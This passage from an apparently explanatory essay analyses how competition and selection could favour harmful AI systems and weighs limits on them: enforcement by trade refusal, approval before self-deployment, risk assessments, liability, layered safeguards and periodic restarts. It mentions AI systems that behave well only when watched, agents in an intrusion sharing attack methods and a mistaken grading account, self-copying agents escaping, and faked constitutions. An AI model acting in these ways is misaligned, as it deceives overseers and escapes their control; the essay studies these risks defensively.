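| Also refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcement | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger share than farms that only refused selfish partners, but barely more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcement gave people the largest share and the most beer. Even so, people's share declined over time under every constitution, and without pragmatic enforcement it was down to about 6% in the last 20 rounds.

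Much of that decline may have had little to do with selection. Each constitution had ten slots for principles, and in each round there was a one-in-four chance that the model would overwrite one at random. Any given principle therefore had a 2.5% chance of disappearing per round, and after 90 rounds overwriting alone would have removed it from about 90% of lineages. If the remaining farms gave half their beer and the others gave none, people would get about 5%, close to what Chassang found. The same rough estimate gives an average of 18% over all 100 rounds, which is more than the simple altruists gave and less than any of the enforcers did. So selection probably sped up the loss among altruists, while enforcement slowed it. There were no runs that gave vacant farms to random parents, which would have directly measured the decline without selection.

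The theory also depends on farms being able to read one another's real constitutions. A farm that faked a strict constitution could trade with enforcers and keep all its beer. Fakes would spread unless enforcers caught a larger share of them than the share of beer the rule gave to people. A rule that gave people 5% of the beer would therefore be much easier to enforce than one that gave them half, because enforcers would need to catch only a little over 5% of fakes instead of over half.

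Farms must also need one another for this kind of enforcement to work. A company that grew both barley and hops could ignore every refusal to trade, and Chassang accepts that the approach can't work once production is highly concentrated. But where countries depend on trade, enforcement doesn't require a world government. Chassang compares it to climate clubs, whose members use access to their markets to reward countries that cut emissions. A club for safe AI could work the same way if its members made things that outsiders couldn't do without.

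### Limits on copying

While people still decide which AI systems run, they can limit copying directly. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* in The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend requiring a person's approval before an AI system can deploy itself or run on its own servers. They also recommend having reviewers check the origin of merged models and of adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and running routine tests that would make deception a disadvantage. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that governments should act before the danger is certain, because the possible harm includes the collapse of society.

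Rana and Singh want regulators to identify the systems that need such limits through an "evolvability risk assessment", which looks for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something alters them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others.
- The system can act on the world, for example through a browser, rented servers or a robot.

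Many ordinary agents already have every property except the ability to copy themselves, so the decision would depend mostly on that ability. Rana and Singh's thresholds are mainly prohibitions and required safeguards. Agents couldn't acquire cloud servers by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would also have to record each system's ancestry and test before release that they could shut it down.

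Epidemiology could supply a numerical threshold for enforcement. Let R be the average number of further copies each unauthorised copy makes before somebody deletes it. If R is 0.8, one escaped copy leads to an average of five copies in total, 1/(1 − R), before the outbreak ends. If R is 0.95, it leads to 20, and if R is above 1, the outbreak can grow without limit. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to catch every copy immediately, but it does need to keep R well below 1, because every extra copy is another chance for a faster-spreading variant to arise.

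The danger would return if people stopped enforcing the limit, as measles does when vaccination lapses. People could safely stop for good only if they eliminated every such system and the means of making more. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to get rid of anything that evolves by noting that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. Weak enforcement can also make the danger worse. Low doses of antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and Chassang warns that laboratories running agents behind weak safeguards may teach those agents to get past stronger ones.

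Harmful methods can spread without any agent copying itself. Chassang notes that agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used a shared message board to pass on attack methods and a mistaken account of how they would be graded, and that later agents adopted both. A regulator who counted only copies would have missed this. Rana and Singh's ancestry records would cover memories and tools, but they might miss a shared message board because it may belong to no single system.

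Rival states would have some reason to enforce these limits without a treaty, since a self-copying AI could damage the country that hosted it. They might still exempt their own military systems. Controlling computing power would be a powerful way to limit competition because, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) explains, people can decide which lineages grow by choosing which systems get computing resources. People would have less control over how those systems designed their successors.

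*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an arrangement that could need less policing. Children would receive copies of their parents' AI, so an AI that helped a family have more surviving children would spread. If this were the only way AI could reproduce, an AI that harmed its family would also reduce its own chances of being copied. But the arrangement would reward large families, and large families aren't always happy. Any AI that could copy itself daily would also spread faster than one that had to wait 25 years for a new generation.

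### Liability and cheap defence

Companies have less reason to prevent harms that affect many people slightly, appear late or are hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). There is also little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Liability could give companies more reason to prevent such harms by making them pay for the ones they cause.

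In the earlier example of two laboratories, haste was the better choice whatever the rival did. Suppose a laboratory that causes a disaster is also penalized. If the penalty is more than about 1.5 times the value of a safe win, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If it is between 0.6 and 1.5 times that value, care is better only when the rival is careful too.

A company can't pay more than it owns, however, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Liability therefore works mainly through smaller accidents and insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports a special rule for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and only the developer would be liable, up to a limit. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but if it is too low, developers will still profit from rushing.

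*Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that insurers will tie premiums to specific safety practices, as they have in cybersecurity. That would reward care every year instead of only after an accident. But cyber insurers have struggled to work out which practices reduce risk most, even though they have far more past losses to study than insurers of AI catastrophes would.

Liability lasts only as long as courts enforce it. European courts have some influence over companies from rival countries, because a foreign company that wants to sell in Europe has to answer to them. They have much less influence over a foreign army or its contractors.

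Cheap defence can deter attacks without the threat of punishment by making them unprofitable. If an attack costs 10, would gain the attacker 100 and succeeds 20% of the time, it makes an average profit of 10. If better security cuts the success rate to 5%, the attacker loses 5 on average. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* proposes using AI to strengthen computer security for this purpose. Every state has a selfish reason to protect itself, so rivals could adopt these defences without trusting one another.

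Some of the benefit lasts, because fixed flaws stay fixed. But new software brings new flaws, and attackers can use AI too. If the cost of the attack fell from 10 to 4, it would be profitable again even at a 5% success rate. Better security also does little to stop people from willingly handing over control.

Chassang suggests keeping some of the most capable models in reserve for monitoring other AI systems, just as doctors reserve certain antibiotics for infections that nothing else can treat. The other systems would have had no chance to adapt to the reserved models. Competition makes this difficult, because a company that holds back its best model gives up sales.

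### Hendrycks's combination of safeguards

Hendrycks recommends using many safeguards together because each has weaknesses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous system in 1,000 gets past them all. Selection makes the failures more likely to be related, since a system that behaves well whenever somebody is watching may get past all three in the same way.

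Some of his safeguards change what an AI system tries to do. For example, the system could make decisions by simulating a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think the theory is to be true. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with happier digital minds, but Kantian delegates would object. The two groups might agree to keep humans and make them happy.

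Other safeguards constrain the system from inside. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the harmful ones. Developers could also use neural networks to search other networks for hidden plans. Hendrycks argues that asking an honest AI about its plans wouldn't be enough, because it might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. As an example of similar self-deception in people, he cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

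A conscience that stops an AI system from taking profitable actions is a competitive handicap, so companies would be tempted to weaken it. Something outside the system has to deter them from removing it. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan" for this purpose, a group of AI systems that band together against any system trying to dominate the others. Chassang's farms do the same by refusing to trade, but the Leviathan would use force. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, or if the group turned against people. Hendrycks would therefore keep the group dependent on humans, but he expects evolutionary pressure against that dependence.

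Hendrycks also wants regulation like that of American aviation, where deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years, and treaties like those that have kept several countries from building nuclear weapons. These have worked among competing airlines and rival states, but both need inspectors for as long as the danger lasts. Beyond these limits, he urges companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures", which comes close to ending the competition.

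### Whether limits must fail in the end

A critic could accept that all these limits would help and still expect them to fail, because competitors will keep looking for ways around them and only one attempt has to succeed. If the limits only reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe to a lower constant level, they delay the catastrophe rather than prevent it.

The best evidence that competition can be kept within limits comes from animal bodies. The distant ancestors of our cells lived and reproduced alone, but our cells normally reproduce only as parts of a body. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes such changes, which biologists call major evolutionary transitions, as suppressing differences in fitness among the parts by preventing them from reproducing independently. Some cells still escape this limit and cause cancer, which kills many animals, but animals have existed for more than 500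 million years.

Most animals begin life as a single cell, which leaves behind the harmful changes that built up in the rest of the parent's body. People could imitate this by regularly restarting AI agents from a thoroughly checked original. Suppose rule-benders start as 1% of agents and spread 1.1 times as fast as the rest. Without restarts, they make up 54% of agents after 50 generations, but if people restart the whole population every ten generations, their share never rises above about 2.6%. People would also have to reset the agents' memories and shared files, or the old habits could return through them.

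Competition between animals also protects the limit on cell multiplication, because an animal whose cells multiply freely tends to leave fewer offspring. This safeguard is harder to imitate, because countless animals died while evolution improved their defences against cancer, and humanity has only one civilisation.

Rival states have kept some rules without a higher authority to enforce them. For thousands of years they have mostly avoided harming one another's envoys, since each wants its own envoys to be safe. Governments have broken this rule many times, but it has survived because they could recover from each breach. Limits on AI could last in the same way if breaches were small enough to recover from.

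Suppose the limits on competition fail seriously once a century, and 1% of such failures are fatal. If that percentage never changes, a fatal failure will happen eventually. But if people learn enough from each failure to make the next one a tenth less likely to be fatal, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever. Aviation became safer by learning from crashes, and Hendrycks notes that its rules "are written in blood". AI developers would have to learn as much from far smaller accidents and tell their rivals about them.
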